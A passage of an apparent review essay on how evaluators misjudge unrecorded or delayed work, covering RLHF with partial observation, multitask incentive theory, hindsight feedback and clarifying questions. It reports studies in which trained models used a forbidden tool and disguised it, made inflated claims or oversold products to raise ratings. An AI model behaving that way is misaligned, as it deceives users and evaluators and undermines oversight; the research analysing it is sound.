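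Such strong suspicion can also teach the agent to do harm. If only one attempt in ten to install CUDA would succeed, the agent should not try. But an evaluator who is 90 percent sure that silence means a hidden failure values the decision to stop at −5.4, when its true value is 0. RLHF then teaches the agent to attempt the install openly, at a true average value of −3.5, because a visible failure scores better than silence. The unrecorded contribution in this case is the sensible decision not to act, which the evaluator undervalues.

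Silence can therefore lead to too much credit or too little, depending on what else could have produced it. A reviewer who trusts silence rewards idleness in the NumPy example and concealment in the CUDA example, while one who distrusts it pushes the agent towards needless reports or attempts. But strong suspicion produces the right behavior when CUDA is likely to install.

### An evaluator who knows the agent

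In all these examples, the evaluator's belief stays fixed while the agent changes. Lang and colleagues also consider an ideal evaluator who knows exactly how the agent and its environment behave and updates beliefs by the rules of probability. They prove that J_obs then equals J, so this evaluator makes no error on average. The evaluator could score an agent correctly without any records by calculating its expected return.

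In the NumPy example, the ideal evaluator knows that silence means success if the agent always attempts a quiet install, because the log would have shown a failure, and that it means the agent stopped if the agent always stops. The evaluator scores the first agent at 2 and the second at 0, which are their true values. It values the same silence at 5 from the first agent and 0 from the second, which the fixed belief in standard RLHF does not allow.

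Even the ideal evaluator can misjudge single episodes. Suppose an agent attempts the quiet install half the time and stops the other half. A quarter of its episodes are silent successes, half are silent stops and a quarter are visible failures. Based on these frequencies, the evaluator gives a silent log a one-in-three chance of being a success and values it at about 1.67. It therefore undervalues each silent success by about 3.33 and overvalues each stop by about 1.67. Stops are twice as common as silent successes, so the errors cancel on average.

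Credit can therefore be misplaced even when the average error is zero, just as it can when a whole team's score is correct. If one worker had produced all the successes and another all the stops, the idle worker would get part of the diligent worker's credit.

Lang and colleagues call the ideal evaluator unrealistic. RLHF also makes it unusually hard to know what such an evaluator must know, because training changes the agent's behavior. People who judged an earlier version may have correctly understood what gaps in its record meant, but that understanding can become wrong as soon as the agent learns from their judgments.

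### From six states to real evaluators

The experiments in the paper check its algebra and provide no evidence about people. Each example has only a handful of states, and a formula replaces the evaluator, giving exact choice probabilities for 28 pairs of episodes. Lang and colleagues ran the training ten times for each case in their table and got the same behavior each time. When they varied the evaluator's belief and the penalties, the CUDA agent switched behavior exactly where the theory predicted. The NumPy agent matched the theory's predictions in all but four settings, where it logged verbosely instead of skipping the install.

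The model's evaluator also holds a probability for every possible history of an episode and averages over them, which no person does. Lang and Forré (2025) accept this criticism in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They suppose instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a robot has grasped a ball, and form an impression of how strongly each feature is present.

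Their version also covers an evaluator who has the full record but lacks the skill to interpret it, such as a person who reads every line of a mathematical proof and still can't tell whether it is correct.

The earlier experiments that Lang and Forré cite as evidence of mistaken beliefs all involve overrating. In one, people watched video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong movement. In another, a language model edited a file and a simulated evaluator wrongly accepted that the model had completed a checklist. Researchers may have found more overrating because it is more common, or because a false success is easier to notice and more alarming than good work that went unrewarded.

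### Tests on language models

Recent tests of training have also focused on overrating. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three small language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on several tasks. In one task, the models answered factual questions by searching, but they could also use a forbidden tool that gave them the correct answers. The training rewarded task success and did not penalise use of the tool.

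All three models used the forbidden tool in less than 1 percent of cases before training and in more than 99 percent afterwards. The share of questions they answered correctly without the tool fell from between 16 and 33 percent to about zero. The theory of deceptive inflation predicts this, because the reward rose for behavior that the developers had forbidden. But the models disguised what they had done in only 5 to 15 percent of cases, by presenting the tool's answers as ordinary search results.

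The other two tasks give weaker support, and their results do not match Li and colleagues' claim that training drove deception to nearly 100 percent in all tasks. In role-playing conversations, where the model had a hidden motive or mistake to admit, deception rose from 88 to 93 percent for one model but fell from 81 to 77 percent for the second and from 69 to 31 percent for the third. In an online shopping task, the models used forbidden tools less often after training, though still about once per purchase attempt.

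*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, before and after RLHF. Where the truth was unknown, the share of cases in which the model made an explicitly positive claim rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent. Where the truth was negative, it rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent. The first increase is larger in percentage points, as the study had predicted, but the second is larger as a multiple. Both are consistent with deceptive inflation. However, this comparison can't show how much of the change came from what evaluators could not see. Measuring that would require training a second model with better-informed evaluators.

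The best-known study with human evaluators is now in doubt. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) asked people to check answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems in 3 to 10 minutes, and concluded that RLHF had made the models better at convincing them. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. In the programming task, they report, the reward came from a program that ran only the two easiest tests for each problem. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original conclusion. They do not dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

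None of these studies measured whether a model gives up real value to make its good work visible, so they don't test overjustification. The evidence is better for its premise, that evaluators underrate good work when they see too little of it. Researchers can test that premise without any training by showing the same judge more or less of the same work.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk where a scripted agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility and then pays or refers the case to someone else. The test set contained 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one planted fault each. An AI judge that read only the customer's request and the final reply wrongly flagged 33 of the 100 correct runs, despite instructions not to treat unseen steps as evidence of failure. The same model flagged none of the correct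 runs when it could read every step and had instructions to check each one.

Some of the planted faults, such as paying a refund without checking eligibility, did not change the reply. The judge with the restricted view flagged these runs exactly as often as the correct runs from which Mohammadi had made them. An agent that did the check therefore received the same verdict as one that skipped it, as assumed in the model of RLHF. That verdict could be too harsh on the agent that did the check or too lenient on the one that skipped it.

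The two judges differed in their instructions as well as in how much they could see. Mohammadi also tried showing the judge every step but asking only about the reply. On faults that left the reply unchanged, it then flagged faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than the matching correct ones. With instructions to check each step, the gap was 100 points. Access to the work was necessary for a fair verdict on these runs, but it wasn't enough, since a smaller model flagged all 100 correct runs even when it could read every step.

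Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested what happens when a system acts on such verdicts. They had a language model write answers that had to meet explicit constraints, then revise them using an AI judge's feedback. The first drafts met 84 percent of the constraints. After revision using feedback from a judge that had not seen the task, the figure fell to 70 percent, so the system must have broken constraints it had originally met. A model told only to revise reached 87 percent, and a model given an exact list of its failures reached 90 percent.

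A judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints did nearly as much damage. The losses grew with each round of revision. Question answering also got worse with feedback from a judge that lacked the source material, while the change in arithmetic could have been due to chance. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the accuracy of a judge's complaints mattered more than how many real faults it found. The experiment tested feedback on individual answers, not training, so it doesn't show what a model would learn over time. But it is direct evidence that a system can lose good work by following an evaluator that lacked the information to recognise it.

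## What happens to effort when only recorded work is rewarded?

In Lang and colleagues' model, training goes wrong because the evaluator misjudges what happened. But people may also neglect unrecorded work even when nobody misjudges it. An employer may know that a task matters but be unable to pay people for doing it well, because no record shows who did it well. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom asked what such an employer should pay for.

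One example is a dispute over whether to pay American teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Both sides could be right, because a bonus affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

### Ten hours and two tasks

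Suppose a worker has ten hours to divide between a recorded task and an unrecorded one. He likes both equally and will split his time however the employer asks. Output is the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other, so neither task produces anything alone. When the wage is fixed, the employer asks for five hours of each and gets an output of 5 × 5 = 25.

The employer adds a bonus of one cent for each recorded hour. The worker no longer has any reason to do the unrecorded task, so he spends all ten hours on the recorded one. Output, which is the product of the hours spent on each task, is 10 × 0 = 0. A larger bonus would have the same effect. The employer does best with no bonus, even if the records measure the recorded task perfectly.

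Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this for a contractor who remodels a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured part, the best contract of the kind they consider pays a fixed sum, even to a contractor who doesn't mind risk. They suggest that this is why home remodeling contracts rarely include incentives for finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts often do, since commercial buyers can check quality more easily. They also mention a simpler explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design.

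The collapse to zero depends on two strong assumptions. The worker must be willing to do some work without a bonus, or a fixed wage would produce nothing, and he must be indifferent between the tasks. Suppose instead that he prefers an even split, and that moving one hour away from it bothers him as much as losing $1, two hours as much as losing $4, and so on with the square of the hours. With a bonus of $2 per recorded hour, he then moves only one hour, and output is 6 × 4 = 24. With a bonus of $6, he moves three hours and output falls to 16. It takes a bonus of $10 to reduce output to zero.

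The harm also depends on how output is calculated. If output were the sum of the hours, any split would give ten and the bonus would do no harm. The example also assumes a fixed working day, although employers usually offer bonuses to get more work. If a bonus led the worker to put in 12 hours, eight on the recorded task and four on the other, output would rise to 32.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give a formula for the best bonus when the worker still does some of each task. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, it amounts to

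best bonus = v_R − d × v_U

Here v_R and v_U are what an extra hour on the recorded and unrecorded tasks is worth to the employer, and d is the number of unrecorded hours that each extra recorded hour displaces. If v_R is $30, v_U is $40 and d is one half, the best bonus is $10 an hour. If d is 0.9 instead, the formula gives −$6, so the employer would ideally charge the worker for recorded hours. In the ten-hour example, d is one and, at an even split, an extra hour of either task is worth the same, so the best bonus is zero.

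Some tasks make others easier. An engineer who repairs a service may learn enough about it to spot a colleague's mistake with less effort. In that case d is negative, and the employer should pay a bonus for the recorded repairs that is larger than the repairs alone are worth.

### An AI whose reward leaves something out

Designers of AI systems face a similar problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares them to people who write contracts, because both have to turn what they want into terms they can put into practice. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyzed an agent that optimizes a reward based on only some of the attributes a person values. Because resources are limited, beyond some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

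Their first theorem states that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the reward includes.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designer wants to maximize the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, but rewards only the first two. The squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. Suppose no value can fall below zero, and the system starts with 1 for each rewarded attribute and 7 for each omitted one, a total of 16. As it moves resources towards the rewarded attributes, the total rises to 20, with all four at 5. The total then falls to about 14.1, with about 7.1 for each rewarded attribute and zero for the others. The reward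 rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1, so the designer can't tell from it when to stop.

The loss in this case is limited. A second theorem gives the conditions under which it has no limit:

- **Bad extremes:** moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each attribute adds less and less value relative to its cost as it grows, given some further technical assumptions.
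- **A low enough floor:** at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere.

An agent that keeps optimizing will then push welfare below any given level, however low, if the floor is low enough, whichever attributes the designer chose to reward. The worker with ten hours doesn't meet the second condition, because he can't work fewer than zero hours on the unrecorded task and the employer can lose at most 25. An engineer can't give fewer than zero warnings either, but an error that nobody catches may do severe damage.

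Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose letting the person revise the reward as conditions change. They prove that this can bring steady improvement if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough. But in their model, the person sees the whole state of the world before each revision. An evaluator who read only records would not know that an omitted attribute had fallen.

An agent may also neglect unrewarded work without abandoning it. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume that effort has diminishing returns and that the agent partly shares its designer's goals. Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between two equally valuable qualities, each yields the square root of the hours spent on it, and the evaluation covers only one. If the agent cares equally about the evaluation and the designer's goals, it will give the covered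 quality twice as much weight as the other and spend eight hours on it and two on the other, for a total value of 4.24. An even split would give 4.47, so the loss is only about 5 percent.

Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as AI agents use more tools, because someone has to check how tools work together as well as how each works alone. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 100 tools form 4,950, so an evaluator who can run only a fixed number of checks per tool will cover a shrinking share. But this argument treats all interactions as equally important. It also assumes that each quality needs a separate check, whereas one test of the final result may detect failures in many qualities.

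### Why firefighting crowds out maintenance

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer knows what the unrecorded task is worth, but in the case studies behind *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman found that real managers may not. They traced the neglect of prevention to a feedback loop they call the capability trap.

A factory that is behind on its production target can catch up by skipping maintenance. Mechanics have more time for urgent repairs, and nobody has to stop a working machine to service it. Machines take months to deteriorate, so output rises at first and the decision looks sound. Then breakdowns increase and the factory falls behind again. Managers respond by cutting maintenance further, which causes more breakdowns.

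The loop can also run the other way, with fewer breakdowns leaving more time for maintenance. But output falls at first because machines have to stop for that maintenance, and managers who see the drop may abandon the effort. They may also blame workers for defects, because the machine operator is close to the defect and the maintenance was skipped long ago. Managers who were promoted for last-minute rescues are likely to favour others like themselves.

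Du Pont, an American chemicals company, found in 1991 that it spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders. Yet its plants' uptime was 10 to 15 percent lower. A team at the company turned a model of the trap into a game so staff could experience years of decline or recovery in a few hours. At plants that had adopted the program by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell an average of 20 percent, while at 23 comparable plants that had not, costs rose 7 percent. This was not a randomized trial, so better-run plants may have joined sooner.

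A BP oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, later used the same game. Its maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months, as managers had expected from the model. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. One team spent $5,000 to stop the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known how to do this for eight years. Repenning and Sterman blame the delay on a belief that there was no time for improvement, so constant pressure to meet today's target can lead people to neglect prevention, just as bonuses can.

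### Do workers shift their effort in practice?

To test the multitask model directly, researchers have to measure work that the employer can't see. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) did this in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, with 126 workers at five Chinese factories that made GPS devices, alarms and clocks. They offered bonuses for quantity worth about 40 percent of base pay. The factories normally checked quality lightly and did not trace defects to individuals, but the researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every item and recorded who made it.

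Under the bonus, hourly output rose by 16.2 percent and the defect rate by 72.4 percent. Both increases were concentrated among workers whose base pay was a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 29 percent and their defect rate by 97 percent. Workers who already earned a piece rate, a fixed sum per item, raised their output by only 3.7 percent, with no statistically significant change in defects. They may have been working close to their limit before the bonus. The published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), also finds a significant trade of quality for quantity only among workers on flat pay.

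This is good evidence that a bonus can draw effort away from unseen quality. It doesn't show that the bonus was a mistake, because the researchers didn't compare the value of the extra output with the cost of the extra defects.

Earlier studies, which Hong and colleagues review, gave mixed results and mostly found small shifts in effort or none. Kremer, Glewwe and Ilias in Kenya, and Muralidharan and Sundararaman in India, found that bonuses for teachers raised student performance on the rewarded measures without lowering it on the unrewarded ones. Hossain and List offered quantity bonuses in one of the same Chinese factories, for tasks whose quality managers could observe, and found no loss of quality.

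Hong and colleagues suggest that in most of these studies the employer could see the unrewarded work and the workers expected to stay, so they had reputations to protect. An experiment by Chetty, Saez and Sandor supports this explanation. When they paid academics to review papers for a journal by a deadline, the reviews arrived sooner. The reviewers' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their reports to the papers' authors, who didn't know their names, became slightly shorter.

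If this explanation is right, the contrary findings mostly concern work that was visible but earned no bonus, so they give little reason to expect people to keep up work that nobody can see. People sometimes neglect visible work too. For example, few academics volunteer for committee service even though universities record it.

### How employers can protect unrecorded work

One reply to the multitask model is that people do unrecorded work because they enjoy it or care about the result. Holmstrom and Milgrom accept this, and their case for a fixed wage depends on it. But workers may also direct their goodwill towards work that others can see. In *For love or money*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and Gneezy ran a field experiment that measured every dimension of effort without the workers' knowledge. Workers repaid a gift from their employer with more observable effort and less unobservable effort.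 Kim and Slonim, however, found that data-entry workers repaid a high flat wage with better quality and no change in quantity. Intrinsic motivation can therefore protect unseen work, but an employer can't count on it.

Another remedy is to separate the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer who can freely divide many small tasks between two identical workers should give one the easiest tasks to measure, with strong bonuses, and the other the hardest to measure, with weaker bonuses and a lighter load. They warn that real tasks are often inseparable, because the person who has to make a part quickly also has to make it carefully. Du Pont already employed mechanics as well as machine operators, but the mechanics still moved from planned maintenance to urgent repairs, and the operators resisted stopping their machines. The engineer in the corridor could warn her colleague only because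 she happened to see his file, so it is hard to assign such warnings to a separate job.

Employers can also reward a broad outcome that depends on both kinds of work. If the worker with ten hours received a share of the output, he would split them evenly, because that would maximize his pay. Ownership has a similar effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that fast-food franchisees pay at most 10 percent of sales in royalties and also gain if the business becomes more valuable. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profit, which on this theory keeps them from chasing sales at the expense of the restaurant's long-term value.

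Paying people for a broad outcome can reward unrecorded work even if nobody finds out about it, but it also makes their pay depend on luck and on their colleagues. A bonus for keeping the payment service running would give the engineer a reason to speak up in the corridor. But outages are rare and have many causes, so she might give a dozen useful warnings and still lose the bonus because of someone else's mistake.

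## Do human raters credit help whose value appears later?

People who rate an AI model's replies often do so within moments of reading them. If the reply is a joke, the rater has already had whatever value it offers. But the value of advice about which television to buy depends on a purchase that nobody has made yet, so the rating is a forecast made before the consequences that would confirm or refute it are known.

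Suppose the engineer's colleague asks two AI assistants to write the configuration file for the payment service. One writes a complete file that allows 50 connections. The other asks how many connections the service needs on a busy day. If a rater scores the replies immediately, they have a finished file from one assistant and only a question from the other, though a good rater might foresee that the question will be far more useful by Friday. The studies below test how well raters, some human and many simulated, judge help before its results are known.

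### Rating advice before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each task, the chatbot can see a table listing the price and eight features of each of three options. The customer cannot see the features and has to ask about them. Each customer must have one particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and sometimes also wants the cheapest option that has it.

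This setup allows an exact measure of how much the advice helped. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product that fails the requirement scores −1. A customer who buys a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, paying $1,600 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,200 scores 0.75.

In training, Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, played the customer. It read conversations with two shops' chatbots and chose the more satisfactory chatbot. In the ordinary version, it chose straight after the conversations. In the hindsight version, it first decided what to buy, and a model then simulated the outcome, such as finding that the television does not have 8K resolution. The customer chose between the chatbots after seeing this outcome. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 such comparisons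 for each task and used them to train smaller models.

With immediate feedback and a standard reinforcement learning method, one small model reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average benefit to customers fell to −0.71. At least 71 percent of customers must have bought something that failed their requirement. With hindsight feedback, average satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but the average benefit was 0.18. In one shopping conversation, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 television as having 8K resolution, though its table did not specify the resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 television that had 8K resolution.

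A chatbot can raise an immediate rating either by improving the customer's choice or by raising the customer's expectations. Overselling no longer raises the rating once the customer learns the simulated outcome, because the simulation does not take the chatbot's claims as input. The simulation need not be very accurate, since the average benefit was still 0.12 when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself.

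The simulation does have to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if it stops after N steps, the estimated difference in value between two chatbots can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step, and γ, a number below 1, is the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current one. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, the error can reach 3.1 after 10 steps but only 0.05 after 50. A simulation that ended on Wednesday would give no credit for Tuesday's warning about Friday's traffic.

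### What people said before and after

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, each of whom did one shopping task with one chatbot. Participants asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

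| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People at first rated the better chatbot no higher than the other one. Their rating of it barely changed when they learned the outcome, so they had overrated the worse chatbot rather than underrated the better one. This distinction matters less in RLHF, because the reward model learns from comparisons between replies, and either error removes the better reply's advantage.

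The study also shows how hard it is to credit help that prevents a mistake, even with hindsight. A customer might learn from an honest chatbot that none of the televisions has 8K resolution and leave without buying. Liang and colleagues gave these customers no further information before the second rating, so they never found out how bad the purchase would have been.

Partial hindsight, in which the customer learns only some of what happened, has a related weakness. In a failure case that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The table listed one at $950 and another at $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 model, which the customer bought. It had adjustable racks, and nothing in the outcome revealed that a cheaper model had them too.

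### Failing to foresee and failing to see

Liang and colleagues distinguish the misprediction they study from the partial view in Lang and colleagues' model, where a fuller log would correct the mistake. A rater who has read a complete log may still mispredict what will follow, and would have to wait for the outcome or see a simulation of it to correct the mistake.

The shopping experiment does not cleanly separate misprediction from missing information. The television's resolution was already set when the customer gave the first rating, but the customer could not see it. Showing people the feature table before they rated would have exposed the false claims without simulating the future. A purer test of misprediction would use advice whose outcome nobody could yet look up, such as a study plan for an exam three months away.

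### Questions that pay off a turn later

A clarifying question is a simple case of help whose value appears later. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) noticed that leading models rarely asked one. Given a question about "football", GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one meaning of the word and answered. Zhang and colleagues speculated that this happens because people usually rank candidate replies without seeing how the conversation continues. Such a rater may prefer a complete answer that presumes too much over a question that leaves the request unanswered. They did not test this explanation on raters.

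To fix this, they score a question by the answers it leads to. Suppose that three of five people who ask about football mean the American game and two mean soccer. A direct answer about the American game satisfies three of them and scores 0.6. If the model instead asks which sport they mean, and answers everyone correctly after they reply, the question scores 1. An irrelevant question could score 0, because nobody's reply would help. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions.

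Models simulated the people in the experiments. Each simulated user had a different target answer, taken from data sets in which several human annotators had answered the same question. Zhang and colleagues trained three small models and tested them on 1,960 questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are high when a system gives the expected answers and few others.

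| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on example questions only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then trained with a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, then trained on the later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on the later answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

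Training on later answers beat training with the single-turn reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Both systems always asked a question, so the reward model only had to choose between questions. The result therefore shows that single-turn scores are a poor way to pick out the useful question, but it doesn't confirm the original suspicion that they rank questions below answers.

The size of the gain from asking is also uncertain. On questions with only one accepted answer, asking raised Llama 3's score from 31.2 to 42.9, though these questions supposedly needed no clarification. Zhang and colleagues conclude that asking questions can help a model recover the right answer in general. The simulated users may have given hints, since the model that played them had seen the target answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow the options without stating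 the answer.

### Scoring a reply by the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended this idea to longer conversations. Their reward for a reply is the average score of the whole conversation over several simulated continuations:

reward(reply) = average over simulated continuations of [task success − length penalty + interactivity]

An AI judge scores interactivity, meaning how well the model engages the user. The simulation runs only a few turns ahead to limit compute.

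One of their examples comes closest to showing the penalty that Zhang and colleagues suspected. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A writes it at once, but also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, neither of which the user requested. Reply B first asks about the user's preferences. An AI judge of helpfulness preferred A. A test of the code gave both replies zero, because A's function was wrong and B had not written one. The forward-looking reward strongly favoured B, especially with two or three future turns. This is a single case with an AI judge, so it shows that the penalty can occur but doesn't show how often people impose it.

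Wu and colleagues also trained models on the same kinds of scores without look-ahead. These models did worse on a document-writing task than models trained with look-ahead, which is better evidence that including future turns caused the improvement. Overall, Wu and colleagues report a relative improvement of 18.5 percent in task performance over the best untrained baseline. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 12.5 to 16.5 percent, and the share of programming problems solved rose from 11 to 13 percent.

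The trained model also asked too often. On a separate test, it asked a question in 53 percent of ambiguous cases, compared with 16 percent for the original model. But it answered only 72 percent of the clear questions directly, compared with 90 percent for the original. Raters are right to mark down the questions that waste the user's time.

Wu and colleagues then asked 201 people to write a document with an assistant over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with the trained assistant than with the original model, and people finished in 10.4 percent less time. Ratings of the original model fell later in the conversation, while ratings of the trained one rose. This is evidence that people credit a collaborative assistant once they have worked with it. Participants gave their first rating only after three turns, when any early question had probably begun to help, so the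 study provides little evidence of how they would have rated the question alone.

### Do people dislike being asked?

An earlier test suggests that people do not object to clarifying questions as such. In *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023), annotators compared two ways of handling 100 ambiguous questions. They could answer a clarifying question and then receive a fitting answer, or receive answers to every interpretation at once. Most annotators preferred the clarifying question in 59 cases and the full set of answers in 33. But the instructions described what would follow the clarifying question, so the annotators did not have to predict it.

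People can even rate an assistant too generously when it asks them questions first. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. Two of every three answers broke a stated requirement. For example, an answer might recommend a lock that the person could install without help but that would arrive after the deadline.

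People who had answered the assistant's questions rated their satisfaction at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for the others. They also spent less time reading the answers (55 seconds on average, compared with 81) and accepted more of the faulty answers unchanged (52 percent, compared with 39 percent). They were more likely to let a fault through when it concerned a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. The questions did some good, since fewer people asked for changes to suit their preferences. Zheng and colleagues could not separate the effect of being asked from the effect of receiving a more personal answer. Either way, satisfaction rose along with the number of errors people let through, so a high rating for an assistant that asks questions does not prove that raters have recognised the questions' value.

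### Failures that users do not signal

The people in that experiment had a form for objections, but in ordinary use many people never say whether an answer helped. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. They call a failure visible if the user reacts to it, for example by correcting the model or repeating the request, invisible if the user gives no sign of a problem, and mixed if the user reacts to some faults and misses others.

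Claude Opus 4.6, a later and more capable model, classified 63 percent of the conversations as failures. Of these, 79 percent were invisible, 12 percent visible and 9 percent mixed. It also sorted the failures that users had missed into eight types, which can overlap:

- **Walkaway:** the user leaves with the goal unmet and says nothing.
- **Silent mismatch:** the model competently answers a different question from the one the user meant.
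- **Confidence trap:** the model states something false with certainty and the user accepts it.
- **Drift:** the conversation loses its connection to the user's goal.
- **Death spiral:** the model keeps repeating much the same output despite corrections.
- **Contradiction unravel:** the model reverses an earlier claim without acknowledging it.
- **Partial recovery:** someone notices a problem, but the correction is incomplete.
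- **Mystery failure:** the goal is unmet and none of the other types explains why.

The first three were the most common. An evaluator who treated a lack of complaints as approval would overrate all of these conversations, just as the trusting evaluator in the earlier examples overrated an agent with an empty log.

Silence is weak evidence in either direction, though. In 63 percent of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no later turn in which to complain. Potts and Sudhof's counts imply that nearly three quarters of the invisible failures came from these conversations, although they deny that these account for most of them, because half of the failures in longer conversations were invisible too. They found about 13,200 visible or mixed failures in total, so if half of the failures in longer conversations were invisible, those conversations contained at most about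 13,200 of the more than 49,000 invisible failures.

The classifications are also an AI model's judgments, and nobody asked the users whether they got what they wanted. Users leave without comment both when an answer is good enough and when they have given up. The annotating model based its final classification on a list of tags that several models had assigned to each turn, such as "user expresses frustration", rather than on the conversation itself. Potts and Sudhof chose this method because two AI annotators agreed on 94 percent of the failure labels when they read the tags, compared with 86 percent when they read the transcripts. Higher agreement doesn't show that the labels are more accurate, since two annotators with less to read may simply have less to disagree about.

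To see whether newer models fail in the same way, Potts and Sudhof had four of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent, which is informative. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this is uninformative because no user saw the new answers or could react to them.

### When real users rate after acting

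User ratings suggest that people judge help differently once they have seen its consequences. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that might lead people to false beliefs, to value judgments that were not their own, or to actions at odds with their values. Users gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. But when a conversation showed that someone had already acted against their values or adopted a judgment that was not their own, often with regret, the approval rate was well below average. Some users had sent personal messages that Claude drafted, and later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

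Approval stayed above average even when users had apparently adopted false beliefs. We would expect this if hindsight lowers approval only when people find out that something went wrong. However, the comparison is between different users and conversations, so it can't show that any one person changed their mind.

An immediate improvement in mood can also be a poor predictor of lasting benefit. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots that sought a relationship with the user to chatbots that avoided one. The relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points more in the moment, but this advantage shrank over repeated sessions and brought no lasting gain in psychosocial health.

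The results from real people thus mostly concern overrating. People approved of advice, answers and company that later proved less valuable than they had seemed. The evidence that raters undervalue delayed help comes largely from simulated users and AI judges. Simulation can be a reasonable substitute in simple tasks. When Liang and colleagues showed 30 people each of ten shopping scenarios, the majority preferred the same chatbot as the simulated customer did in every scenario. But this doesn't show how a person would rate a clarifying question, and *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), which tests when models should ask one, also uses a simulated user. None of these studies had people rate a question as soon as they read it and again after seeing the answer it made possible, which would be a direct test.

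## Does grading each step credit reasoning that is not written down?

A line in a worked solution, like a clarifying question, is valuable because of what it makes possible later. Developers can train a model, called a process reward model, to score each line of a language model's written solution to a mathematics problem. But the solution may leave out the idea that solved the problem, in which case the process reward model has no line to credit for that idea.

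### From human labels to sampled completions

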